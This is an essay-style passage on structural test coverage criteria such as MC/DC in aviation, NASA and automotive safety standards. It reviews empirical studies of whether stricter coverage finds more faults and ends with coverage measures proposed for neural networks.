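Even the earlier record is weak evidence for the standard. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, which grew out of a 2014 workshop, conclude that "the argument from history is unconvincing". Holloway had been less sceptical in 2012, when he called the evidence for the standard's success quite strong. They point out that a third factor, such as careful developers, could explain both compliance and safety. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standard. Nobody had measured the correlation between compliance and safety,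 and measuring it would be hard because accidents are rare and assessors seem to differ in strictness.

Crediting coverage in particular for a good safety record is even harder, because Level A developers meet 71 objectives and the aircraft also goes through a separate safety process. A good overall record suggests that these requirements together are not badly lax. It cannot show whether Level A software would have been just as safe with decision coverage, or whether Level C software needed its coverage objective at all.

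A better test would compare the levels with each other. Graydon and Holloway report McDermid's proposal to test whether standards work better at higher levels, and suggest checking whether bug, incident and accident reports show fewer dangerous faults at those levels. Companies hold most of the necessary data and may not want to release it. Graydon and Holloway found differing opinions about MC/DC and little public data on it. There was also no agreed definition of what it means for a standard to work. It might mean that the standard limits uncertainty about safety, prevents known mistakes, keeps out incompetent developers, or gives certifiers leverage over unsafe designs.

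### NASA's single rule

NASA's software engineering rules require 100% MC/DC for every software component identified as safety-critical, whatever the size of the project (*SWE-219*). Any shortfall needs a review and a waiver with a stated rationale. DO-178C requires only decision coverage for software that could cause a hazardous but not catastrophic failure, while NASA would require MC/DC for the same software if the project classed it as safety-critical.

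NASA's main reason for requiring MC/DC is to protect against the loss of a crew or vehicle. It argues that anything less could leave untested some set of conditions on which a safety-critical decision depends. Taken strictly, this argument would require multiple condition coverage, because MC/DC also leaves some combinations untested. NASA instead describes MC/DC as a compromise between rigour and effort that still has a high probability of detecting errors, but it gives no data for that probability.

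NASA justifies the 100% figure by arguing that every uncovered line or decision is an unknown risk, and that a common benchmark reduces ambiguity between teams. It overstates what MC/DC guarantees when it says that full coverage ensures thorough testing of all execution paths. Two tests can achieve MC/DC on a program with two independent if-statements in a row while taking only two of its four paths. NASA also wrongly cites DO-178B as requiring MC/DC at Level A or B, although Level B required only decision coverage.

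The rule has exceptions in practice. According to NASA's guidance, projects often cannot achieve full MC/DC on commercial operating systems such as VxWorks, which were not designed for this kind of testing. Depending on the mission's risk tolerance, a project may instead test the critical functions and rely on the vendor's certification and the product's history of use.

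## Whether stricter coverage finds more faults

Aviation companies seldom publish their test results, so the public evidence on whether stricter coverage finds more faults comes mainly from a satellite case study, a disputed comparison of military aircraft code, and experiments in which researchers plant faults in programs and count how many the tests catch.

### The HETE-2 satellite

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) studied the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small satellite that MIT was building for NASA to observe gamma-ray bursts. The software kept the satellite pointed in the right direction, and its failure could end the mission. It had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes, from stopping the satellite's tumbling after launch to routine work in orbit.

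The testing followed the order that DO-178B prescribes, starting with functional tests written from the specification. These tests ran in a simulator that reproduced the satellite's motion, the direction of the sun and the magnetic field. They found several errors, including a threshold a thousand times too large and a mode that could end before its required delay had passed.

Dupuy and Leveson then measured MC/DC and added tests for the gaps, most of which were in error-handling code. The functional tests had never simulated a failed sensor reading, an impossible mode number or a clock that jumped backwards. Most of the added tests showed that the code worked, but a few exposed errors. One error let a bad magnetometer value crash the program, because the code used a pointer it had never set. Another made the software discard the data from all the sun sensors when one had a fault. Discarding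 all the data is reasonable during a brief communication failure, but not when a sensor has permanently failed.

The coverage analysis also revealed an error involving the satellite's solar paddles. Opening the paddles changes how the satellite's mass is distributed, so the controller stores two inertia matrices and selects one by checking a variable called "paddles-deployed". In an early version of the code, this variable was 0 when the paddles were stowed and 1 when they were deployed. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value for "all deployed" became 1111 in binary, or 15. Several places in the code still compared the variable with 1, so the controller used the matrix for stowed paddles when all four were deployed.

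The functional tests missed this because the two matrices are similar, so the simulated satellite behaved almost normally. The coverage tools, which did not depend on the satellite's behaviour, showed that the tests had never made the comparison true because of the outdated notation. An error with the same variable also blocked a direct switch from mode 2 to mode 8. No functional test checked for that switch, because the specification did not mention it.

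Dupuy and Leveson concluded that MC/DC found errors that weaker criteria could not have. Their evidence is thin. It rests on one problem that came to light only because MC/DC required testing the second condition in a decision, and they say this problem would have caused no damage. They acknowledge that decision coverage could also have caught the paddles error, though they attribute this to the decision happening to contain an "or" instead of an "and". The choice between the two matrices has only one condition, with a separate statement in each branch, so even statement coverage would have shown that one branch never ran.

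Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of testing time. Full MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. The programmers had mostly used nested if-statements instead of compound conditions. Dupuy and Leveson consider that style harder to read and more error-prone, so code that is easy to cover may be worse in other ways.

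The paper warns that "one data point is inadequate to come to definitive conclusions". The study also had no comparison group that spent the same 40% of the time on further functional tests, so it is unclear how many of the errors those tests would have found.

### Level A and Level B code on the C-130J

Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ reached a less favourable conclusion in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, a 2003 article in the defence software journal CrossTalk. Analysts had used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on a range of military aircraft software and found between 4 and 500 anomalies per thousand lines. German reported no significant difference in anomalies between Level A software, the only level that requires MC/DC, and less critical software, so the comparison gave no evidence that MC/DC helps. He concluded that even the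 most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. The article gives anomaly rates by programming language but not by software level.

Other engineers took this as evidence against MC/DC. Thomas (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a thread on a mailing list for system safety engineers, cited the analysis to show that software can keep a very high density of defects after MC/DC testing. Daniels (2019) replied in the same thread that the data could not support any conclusion about DO-178B verification. Daniels had led one of the teams that analysed the software of the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft, in about 1996. The teams were short of time and had to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. When another engineer asked whether this was true of all the code, Daniels said that some of it might have been through full verification but most had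 not.

The anomaly counts also need careful interpretation. Daniels explained that the analysts recorded about seven categories of anomaly, ranging from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. German estimated that about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. The program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer who reviewed it for certification rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement elsewhere, so its anomaly rate is not evidence about software that passes certification.

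German also found surprising amounts of dead code in the Level A and Level B software, which fits this account. Structural coverage analysis is supposed to reveal dead code, so the most likely explanation is that the engineers had not yet done the analysis, although they could also have done it badly.

If most of the Level A code had not yet undergone MC/DC testing, which is what distinguishes Level A from Level B, the similar anomaly rates show almost nothing about whether MC/DC removes faults. At most, they suggest that developers did not write noticeably cleaner code for Level A before verification began. Anomaly rates differed more between programming languages, averaging 4 per thousand lines for SPARK, 25 for Ada, and between 26 and 167 for C. But there was only one SPARK program, and Ellims (2019) pointed out in the thread that its programmers may have been better.

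### Separating coverage from the number of tests

Stricter coverage criteria usually require more tests, and more tests usually catch more faults. To show that a criterion has value beyond requiring more tests, a researcher has to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of tests.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to do this with five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program, they randomly selected from the developers' own tests to make 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on up to 3,000 tests where a program had enough. This produced 31,000 suites in total. They measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and "modified condition coverage", which they describe as very similar to MC/DC.

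They measured fault detection by mutation testing. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted function call. A test suite catches a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test suites, coverage was closely related to the share of mutants caught. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that both measures rank the suites identically. The relationship was weaker among suites of equal size. For the program Joda Time, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the coverage criterion.

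All three coverage criteria ranked the test suites in nearly the same order, so the stricter ones added little information. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

Inozemtseva and Holmes's experiment is weak evidence about aviation, however, because none of the test suites came close to full coverage on the strictest criterion, modified condition coverage. Even all the developers' tests together achieved only 9% to 70%, depending on the program, while Level A requires 100% MC/DC. Some of the earlier studies they review found that coverage and fault detection were related only when coverage was high. They acknowledge that they may have missed such an effect, but doubt that it would be useful to most developers, who, unlike developers of Level A software, rarely reach such levels.

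In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) object to holding test suite size fixed when measuring the effect of coverage. They point out that developers write tests to try a new feature, reproduce a bug or reach untested code, rather than to reach a set number of tests. Coverage and size therefore rise together, and holding one fixed makes the other look less important than it is. If size completely determined coverage, fixing the size would leave no variation in coverage to correlate with fault detection.

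A second problem arises when the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault. If coverage follows a normal distribution, its correlation with such a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed

e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of suites that detect the fault, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p above it. The maximum correlation is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when one in ten or nine in ten do. One fault in their data is detected by 23 of the 6,068 available tests. A random suite with a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, so even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of at most 0.56. This objection applies to later studies of individual real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants caught, so only the first objection applies to their result.

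Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built 100 suites by going through the existing tests in random order and keeping only those that added coverage. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size, so the benefit of coverage did not come only from making suites larger. The experiment did not compare MC/DC with weaker criteria, so it does not show whether a stricter criterion is worth the extra effort.

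### When coverage becomes the target

The HETE-2 project used coverage to find gaps in tests that already had another purpose. A tool can instead generate inputs specifically to satisfy a coverage criterion. Gay, Staats and colleagues studied the effects of this approach in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*.

They used seven systems. Four came from the avionics company Rockwell Collins: two parts of a cockpit display manager, and the vertical and lateral logic of a flight guidance system. The others were a NASA model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of a drug infusion pump. They made 250 mutants of each system. They used a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states, to generate a test input sequence for each item the criterion required. They then removed redundant tests and compared the remaining suites with random tests of the same total length.

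The table gives the median share of mutants caught when the tests checked only the program's outputs, as is usual in practice.

| System | Generated for decision coverage | Random tests of the same length | Generated for MC/DC | Random tests of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 34.2% | 57.6% | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 31.0% | 41.1% | 59.3% | 78.2% |
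| Display manager 1 | 13.1% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Display manager 2 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 20.1% | 2.0% | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, manager | 25.5% | 8.9% | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 35.7% | 14.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The tests generated for MC/DC caught more mutants than those generated for decision coverage in all seven systems. But in the four avionics systems, random tests of the same length did better than the tests generated for either criterion. Random tests did badly on the other three systems because much of their behavior starts only after a specific series of conditions. The tests generated for MC/DC still missed more than half of the mutants in those three systems.

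Gay and colleagues also tried coverage as a supplement to random testing, generating random tests first and then keeping the ones that added coverage. In the avionics systems, these tests usually did slightly better than random tests of the same length and never did worse.

In these supplementary results, the share of mutants caught for the vertical guidance logic rose from 61.7% with decision coverage to 81.9% with MC/DC. But for random suites of matching lengths it rose from 57.3% to 76.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from having more tests. The lateral logic shows the same pattern. These results suggest that an easier way of adding tests might have worked about as well on these systems. MC/DC is still useful, since engineers have no other obvious way to know how many tests are enough.

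The generated tests did poorly largely because of masking. They tended to last only one or two steps and to leave most inputs at their default values, so they ran the required code without letting its effects reach an output. A three-line program, adapted from one in the study, shows how this can happen:

- R := A and B and (D or not C)
- S := R or C
- output := S and (B or D)

Suppose two tests set B, C and D to true and change only A. The value of R changes with A, which is all that MC/DC requires for that condition. But S is true in both tests because C is true, so the output does not change. If the programmer had typed "not A" by mistake, both tests would still pass. Setting C to false would let the change reach the output and reveal the mistake.

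A newer criterion, observable MC/DC, requires each condition's effect to reach something that the test checks. For the vertical guidance logic, tests generated for this criterion caught 97.5% of the mutants, compared with 59.3% for ordinary MC/DC. Random tests of the same length caught 77.4%, so the number of tests does not explain the improvement. But observable MC/DC is harder to satisfy. In the three systems from outside Rockwell Collins, the generated tests met only 51% to 76% of its requirements.

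The two infusion pump systems also had older versions with real faults. Since all the faults were in one version of each system, Gay and colleagues counted the share of tests that failed instead of the share of faults found. In the pump manager, 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. When the tests also checked internal variables, 46.0% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 34.4% of the random tests. The MC/DC tests had evidently triggered faults whose effects did not reach an output.

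Many of the real faults were omissions. For example, the pump could start an infusion with an empty drug reservoir. Coverage cannot direct anyone to a check that the programmer never wrote. Mutants are changes to existing code, so experiments that rely on them probably overstate how well coverage finds such faults.

Coverage can also mislead a team that wants to shorten its testing. The team could delete every test that adds no coverage without lowering its coverage score. Chen and colleagues simulated this and found that the reduced suites lost much of their ability to detect faults.

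DO-178C does not allow tests written only to achieve coverage, but Gay and colleagues expect some testers to generate them anyway to save money. Any criterion for measuring tests can also become a target for generating them. Requiring developers to explain a set percentage of a neural network's computation would similarly tempt them to produce whatever explanations raise that percentage.

### Tests written by language models

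Language models now write many tests, usually after reading the code they are supposed to test. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), most of the suites that ran had line coverage near 100%, but the share of mutants they caught varied widely. That share had a correlation of only 0.11 with line coverage and 0.10 with branch coverage, partly because coverage cannot distinguish good suites from bad ones when nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Suites with more test functions even tended to catch a smaller share of mutants, with a correlation of −0.31.

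In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 318 Java methods with real bugs from Defects4J, each in a faulty and a corrected version, and had 11 models write 101,123 tests in total for both versions. When the models had seen the corrected code, some coverage measures helped show which models wrote tests that would catch the bug, even among suites of equal size. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that the number of tests explained the relationship.

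When the models had been given the faulty code, coverage was no longer a reliable guide to whether the tests would find faults. Like a human tester who works from the code, a model can mistake a faulty result for the expected one. Certification is closer to this situation, because nobody knows in advance whether the code is correct. This is another reason for the aviation rule that tests must come from the requirements.

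## Graded recommendations for car software under ISO 26262

Car makers use the same three coverage criteria as aircraft makers, but they grade danger differently and have more freedom to depart from the criteria. Their standard is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which engineers call ISO 26262. It first appeared in 2011 and adapts IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, to road vehicles. The car industry also had to decide how much coverage to require for each degree of danger, so its answer is a useful check on the aviation levels.

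### From a hazard to an ASIL

The automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. (Aviation's letters run the other way.) Engineers determine it for each hazard in each relevant driving situation, using three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the car is in that driving situation. E3 covers roughly 1% to 10% of operating time, and E4 anything above that.
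- Controllability runs from C1 to C3 and describes how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. At C2, at least 90% of drivers could avoid it, and at C3 fewer could.

The standard has a table of results for all 36 combinations, but adding up the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. Only one combination leads to ASIL D, and half lead to no ASIL.

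Suppose a software fault could switch off both headlights while the car is travelling fast on an unlit road at night. The car could leave the road and kill someone, so the severity is S3. If such roads account for a few per cent of driving time, the exposure is E3. Most drivers, but not all, would be able to brake and pull over, which suggests C2. The three numbers add up to 8, so the hazard gets ASIL B. The engineers then set a safety goal, such as "the headlights must not both go out unintentionally", and the software requirements derived from this goal inherit its ASIL.

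The result depends on judgement. If another team estimated that unlit roads made up 11% of driving time, the same fault would get ASIL C.

As in aviation, none of the ratings estimates how likely the software is to fail, since exposure concerns only the driving situation. But car makers, unlike aircraft makers, can also take into account that the situation is rare or that the driver can cope. A fault that could kill someone gets no ASIL if it is dangerous only in a very rare situation (E1) that most drivers could handle (C2).

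### The coverage table

ISO recommends coverage criteria for unit tests, which exercise the smallest separately testable parts of a program. The last column of the table below gives the aviation levels for comparison.

| Criterion | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D | Aviation objective at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement coverage | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Levels A, B, C |
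| Branch coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Levels A, B |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Level A |

Some copies of this table are wrong. LHP, an engineering company, reverses the row for statement coverage, putting the stronger recommendation at ASIL C and D. The mistake is easy to make because people expect every recommendation to get stronger as the danger grows. ISO probably weakened this one at those levels because branch coverage, which it highly recommends there, already includes statement coverage in ordinary code.

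### What "highly recommended" requires

ISO lists the three criteria as alternatives, so developers must apply "an appropriate combination of methods" for the ASIL, and they may choose methods that are not in the table. They should prefer highly recommended methods to recommended ones, but this preference is not compulsory, because ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. They must give a rationale for their choice, even if they choose only one method. An ASIL D team could therefore skip MC/DC if it had a good enough argument for using something else. Most teams still have a reason to follow the table, because ISO accepts a rationale based on the listed methods as sufficient.

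The unit-testing clause requires developers to measure structural coverage and decide whether it is sufficient, but it doesn't set a percentage. If coverage is insufficient, they must add tests or provide "a rationale based on other methods". According to a note, having no target, or a low one, counts as insufficient unless the developers justify it.

Suppose a team's tests take 190 of the 200 branches in a unit. Six of the missing branches implement a requirement that nobody tested, so the team writes tests for them. Three others run only in a different model of car, and the last contains debugging code. The team could leave these four untested, explain why, and have an engineer inspect them. ISO's examples of acceptable rationales include different software configurations, inspections and "accepted dead code", such as code for debugging, whereas aviation developers would have to remove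 dead code.

Many car makers draw a program as a diagram and generate the code from it automatically. ISO 26262 also lets them measure coverage on the diagram instead of the code, using analogous criteria, if they have evidence that the result is representative of the code. Anyone who proposes a coverage measure for neural networks could reasonably face the same condition and have to show that the new measure provides what the old one did.

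### The same criteria, matched differently

Both industries demand MC/DC most strongly only at the highest grade. At lower grades, ISO recommends all three criteria even for ASIL A, whereas aviation's Level D requires none of them. Aviation also generally reserves its "catastrophic" class for failures that could kill many people. A failure that might kill one or two passengers is usually classed as "hazardous", which corresponds to Level B, where decision coverage is required. In a car, a failure that might kill one person can be rated ASIL D if the driving situation is common and the driver can do little to prevent the harm. ISO highly recommends MC/DC at that grade.

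ISO 26262 is also less binding than DO-178. An aircraft developer has to meet the objectives or persuade the regulator to accept an alternative. Electronic Design's *Software Process Standards Ensure Safe Transportation*, an older trade article, describes representatives who can veto a product that does not comply with DO-178. At the time, no law required car software to comply with ISO 26262, and nobody had the authority to stop the sale of a car whose software did not comply. ISO still describes its standards as voluntary, although a car maker can require compliance in its contracts with suppliers.

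According to the software company Qt, the European railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends branch coverage only at the upper two of its four safety integrity levels, while ISO 26262 does so at the upper three. The difference matters because the levels in one industry don't correspond to known levels in another. Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues (2012), in *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards*, compared the standards of six industries and could offer only "tentative" equivalences between their levels.

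The differences do not prove that the pairings are arbitrary. Unlike a pilot, a driver can pull over, and a car maker may sell millions of copies of the same software, so the right amount of testing could well differ. But to derive the pairings, one would have to show how such facts lead to a particular criterion at a particular level. ISO's unit-testing clause explains what coverage analysis is for, such as revealing weak tests, inadequate requirements and unintended functionality, but not why branch coverage should become highly recommended at ASIL B rather than ASIL C. One of its examples allows developers to justify a coverage level by "the state of the art", meaning what others do.

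The two industries' agreement about MC/DC is weaker support than it seems, because they did not reach it independently. MC/DC came from aviation, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, also highly recommends MC/DC only at the highest of its four levels. Most plausibly, committees inherited the order of the criteria and then chose the cut-offs by negotiation and experience, as the DO-178C committee seems to have done.

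### Half the methods, or three quarters

ISO wrote the software requirements in ISO 26262 for programs that people write or generate from a design. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed whether each requirement still makes sense for a component trained on labelled examples. They used the 2011 edition, which contains 83 software methods, only three of which are coverage criteria for unit tests.

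They identified two obstacles. First, nobody can fully specify some tasks. No list of rules captures everything that counts as a pedestrian, and a set of training examples is a poor substitute because, unlike a specification, it doesn't cover every possible input. Second, people cannot interpret the trained component.

They estimated the effect of each obstacle by judging which methods would remain usable. They counted a highly recommended method twice and a recommended one once, calculated the usable share at each ASIL, and averaged the four results. "Verification" here means checking the design and code by methods such as inspection and static analysis, rather than by running tests.

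| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

Losing interpretability thus removes about three quarters of verification and almost none of testing. These figures measure how much of the standard's toolkit remains usable, not how much safety a developer loses, since a highly recommended method need not be twice as useful as a recommended one. They do show, as the coverage table does not, that many of the other methods depend on engineers reading the code. ISO never had to set a threshold for understanding code, because engineers could already read it. A coverage figure for a neural network would lack most of the support that those other methods provide.

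Salay and Czarnecki concluded that the three coverage criteria are "not directly applicable" to learned components but similar measures could serve the same purpose. Branch coverage and MC/DC carry over easily to a decision tree, which is a series of explicit yes-or-no questions. For neural networks, they pointed to neuron coverage and an adapted form of MC/DC, both new at the time. They gave no evidence that these measures reveal unintended functions, a stated purpose of coverage in the 2011 edition. exida, a safety consultancy, also lists code coverage among the techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models.

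Some of their other proposals come closer to an interpretability requirement:

- Developers must write a conventional program if they can specify the task completely. Detecting any obstacle within 10 metres might qualify, but detecting pedestrians would not.
- If they do need machine learning, they must choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case.
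- They must analyse why the component passed or failed its tests, because passing for the wrong reason is a kind of unintended functionality.

The last proposal depends on explanations that describe how the model reached its output. Salay and Czarnecki reject explanations from a system that has learned to imitate human justifications, since such explanations may have nothing to do with the model's internal process. They set no percentage for how much of a model the developers must explain. They assume that each learned component has a well-defined job within a conventional design, so their scheme does not cover a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

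### ISO/PAS 8800 and the project-specific argument

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), its guidance for AI in cars. In the introduction, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for their particular project.

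ISO 26262 still applies to the conventional software around a trained model. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a component that prepares data for a neural network. If that component does not itself use AI, engineers assess it under ISO 26262, so the coverage table applies, and they assess the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses a stop sign detector as a worked example. Developers must show that an AI system meets its safety requirements and provide confidence that it has no unintended functionality. They derive test cases partly by methods from ISO 26262, such as analysing requirements and boundary values. The tests must adequately cover the inputs the system is supposed to handle.

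In the example, engineers start from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They account for the camera seeing each sign in many frames and the car needing room to brake, and so require the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it. They combine this requirement with limits on false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. They then have to justify the claim that a detector with this score meets the original requirements.

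The detector must also reach 0.90 in varied conditions. Hawkins lists four settings each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, and asks for data on every viable combination. This resembles multiple condition coverage, applied to the input instead of the code, and the number of combinations likewise multiplies with each added condition. There are 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each of the 43 types of sign in the original data needs its own examples. Many of these may not be viable, but the developers in the example start with only about 52,000 images and have to create synthetic ones to fill gaps.

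The thresholds in Hawkins's example concern the detector's performance, not the structural coverage of the network, though he notes that the example leaves out some of the document's requirements. Unlike the coverage levels, these thresholds follow from a stated limit on risk, at least in outline. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) questions whether developers can always derive thresholds this way. It says ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. Nobody has such a breakdown ready for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

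Interpretability has a minor place in the guidance. A 2024 ISO draft listed saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, and "interpretable latent features" among many possible development measures. Both appear in an informative annex, so developers are not required to use them, let alone to explain a set share of the model.

Engineers can also limit what an opaque component can do. Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low could lead to overcharging and, at worst, a runaway rise in temperature. They therefore add a simple conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level without understanding the network, but the network must still meet some of the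 safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene for every way the network might fail.

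## Neuron coverage and MC/DC for neural networks

Salay and Czarnecki suggested neuron coverage and an adapted form of MC/DC for neural networks. Researchers have since tried such measures on networks ranging from digit recognizers to language models.

Neural networks need their own coverage measures because ordinary code coverage reveals very little about a trained network. In a program that runs a simple network, the only decision apart from those that control the loops is whether the weighted total of a neuron's inputs is above zero. If it is not, the neuron outputs zero instead of the total, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The same line of code handles every neuron, so a single input will usually make the decision true for some neurons and false for others, which achieves full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. That input would probably do the same in a network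 with random weights. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) likewise argues that a network's flow of control does not represent what it learned in training.

### Is MC/DC trivial or intractable?

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that MC/DC fails for neural networks in one of two ways, depending on the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the function is smooth, such as the arctangent, the neurons contain no if-statements, so one test satisfies MC/DC. If it is ReLU, every neuron contains an if-statement, and the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which they say makes MC/DC intractable.

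They are right about smooth functions, including the more common tanh. But they confuse outcomes with combinations of outcomes in their argument about ReLU. Suppose a programmer writes a separate if-statement for each of n neurons. Each is a decision with a single condition, so MC/DC requires it to be true in one test and false in another, for a total of 2n outcomes. The first test produces n of them, one per neuron. At worst, each of the other n needs its own test, so n + 1 tests are enough if every outcome is possible.

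A network of n neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ on-off patterns, but MC/DC does not require tests to produce all of them. Such a requirement would be closer to path coverage, which requires tests to take every route through a program.

| Neurons | On and off outcomes | Most tests needed for MC/DC | Possible on-off patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 64 | 33 | about 4.3 billion |
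| 300 | 600 | 301 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The last column is an upper limit, because many patterns cannot occur. Each first-layer neuron divides the possible inputs along a flat boundary. With four inputs, 16 such boundaries create at most 2,517 regions, so the 16 neurons can produce at most 2,517 of the 65,536 combinations of on and off.

Finding the tests may still be difficult, because it can be very hard to work out whether any input switches on a particular neuron deep inside a network. But programmers can avoid the if-statement by computing ReLU as the larger of the total and zero, and one test then achieves MC/DC for a ReLU network too. For code as people normally write it, "trivial" is the better description whichever activation function they use.

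### Two measures for neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 as part of DeepXplore, a tool that alters images until similar networks disagree about them. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

(number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (total number of neurons)

DeepXplore first scales the outputs in each layer to between 0 and 1. Other researchers often skip the scaling and set the threshold t to zero, so that a neuron counts as covered once any test activates it. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

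Sun and colleagues designed their criteria to resemble MC/DC. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its total is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Under their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if, between the tests:

- the earlier neuron changes sign,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and
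- the later neuron changes sign.

The score is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. The number of pairs grows with the number of connections, so it is large but not exponential. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because a neuron that changes sign is positive in one of the two tests.

### A worked example

Suppose a network compares two sensor readings, x and y, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 2. It has two hidden neurons, p and q, and one output:

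- p = ReLU(x − y − 1)
- q = ReLU(y − x − 1)
- output = p + q − 1, with an alarm if the output is positive

| Test | x | y | p | q | Output | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |

Tests 1 and 2 switch on every neuron, so neuron coverage is already 100%. But the alarm sounds in both, so a network that always raised the alarm would pass them too.

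Sign-sign coverage of the two connections to the output also requires test 3. Between tests 1 and 3, p switches off, q stays off, and the output changes sign. The same happens between tests 2 and 3, with p and q swapped. The three tests correspond to those that achieve MC/DC for (A or B). No test can switch on both p and q, because x and y cannot each exceed the other.

Suppose training had gone slightly wrong, and the output subtracted 3 instead of 1. The alarm would then sound only for readings more than 4 apart. All three tests would still pass with full coverage on both measures, even though the alarm would not sound for readings 3 apart. Code coverage has the same weakness, as the mistyped altitude threshold showed, but in that case the engineer could write boundary tests from the requirement.

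A network can also change its decision without any hidden neuron switching on or off. If x exceeds y by 1.5 and then by 2.5, p is on and q is off both times, but the alarm sounds only the second time. To address this, Sun and colleagues added three criteria that also count large changes in a neuron's value. The developer has to decide what counts as large.

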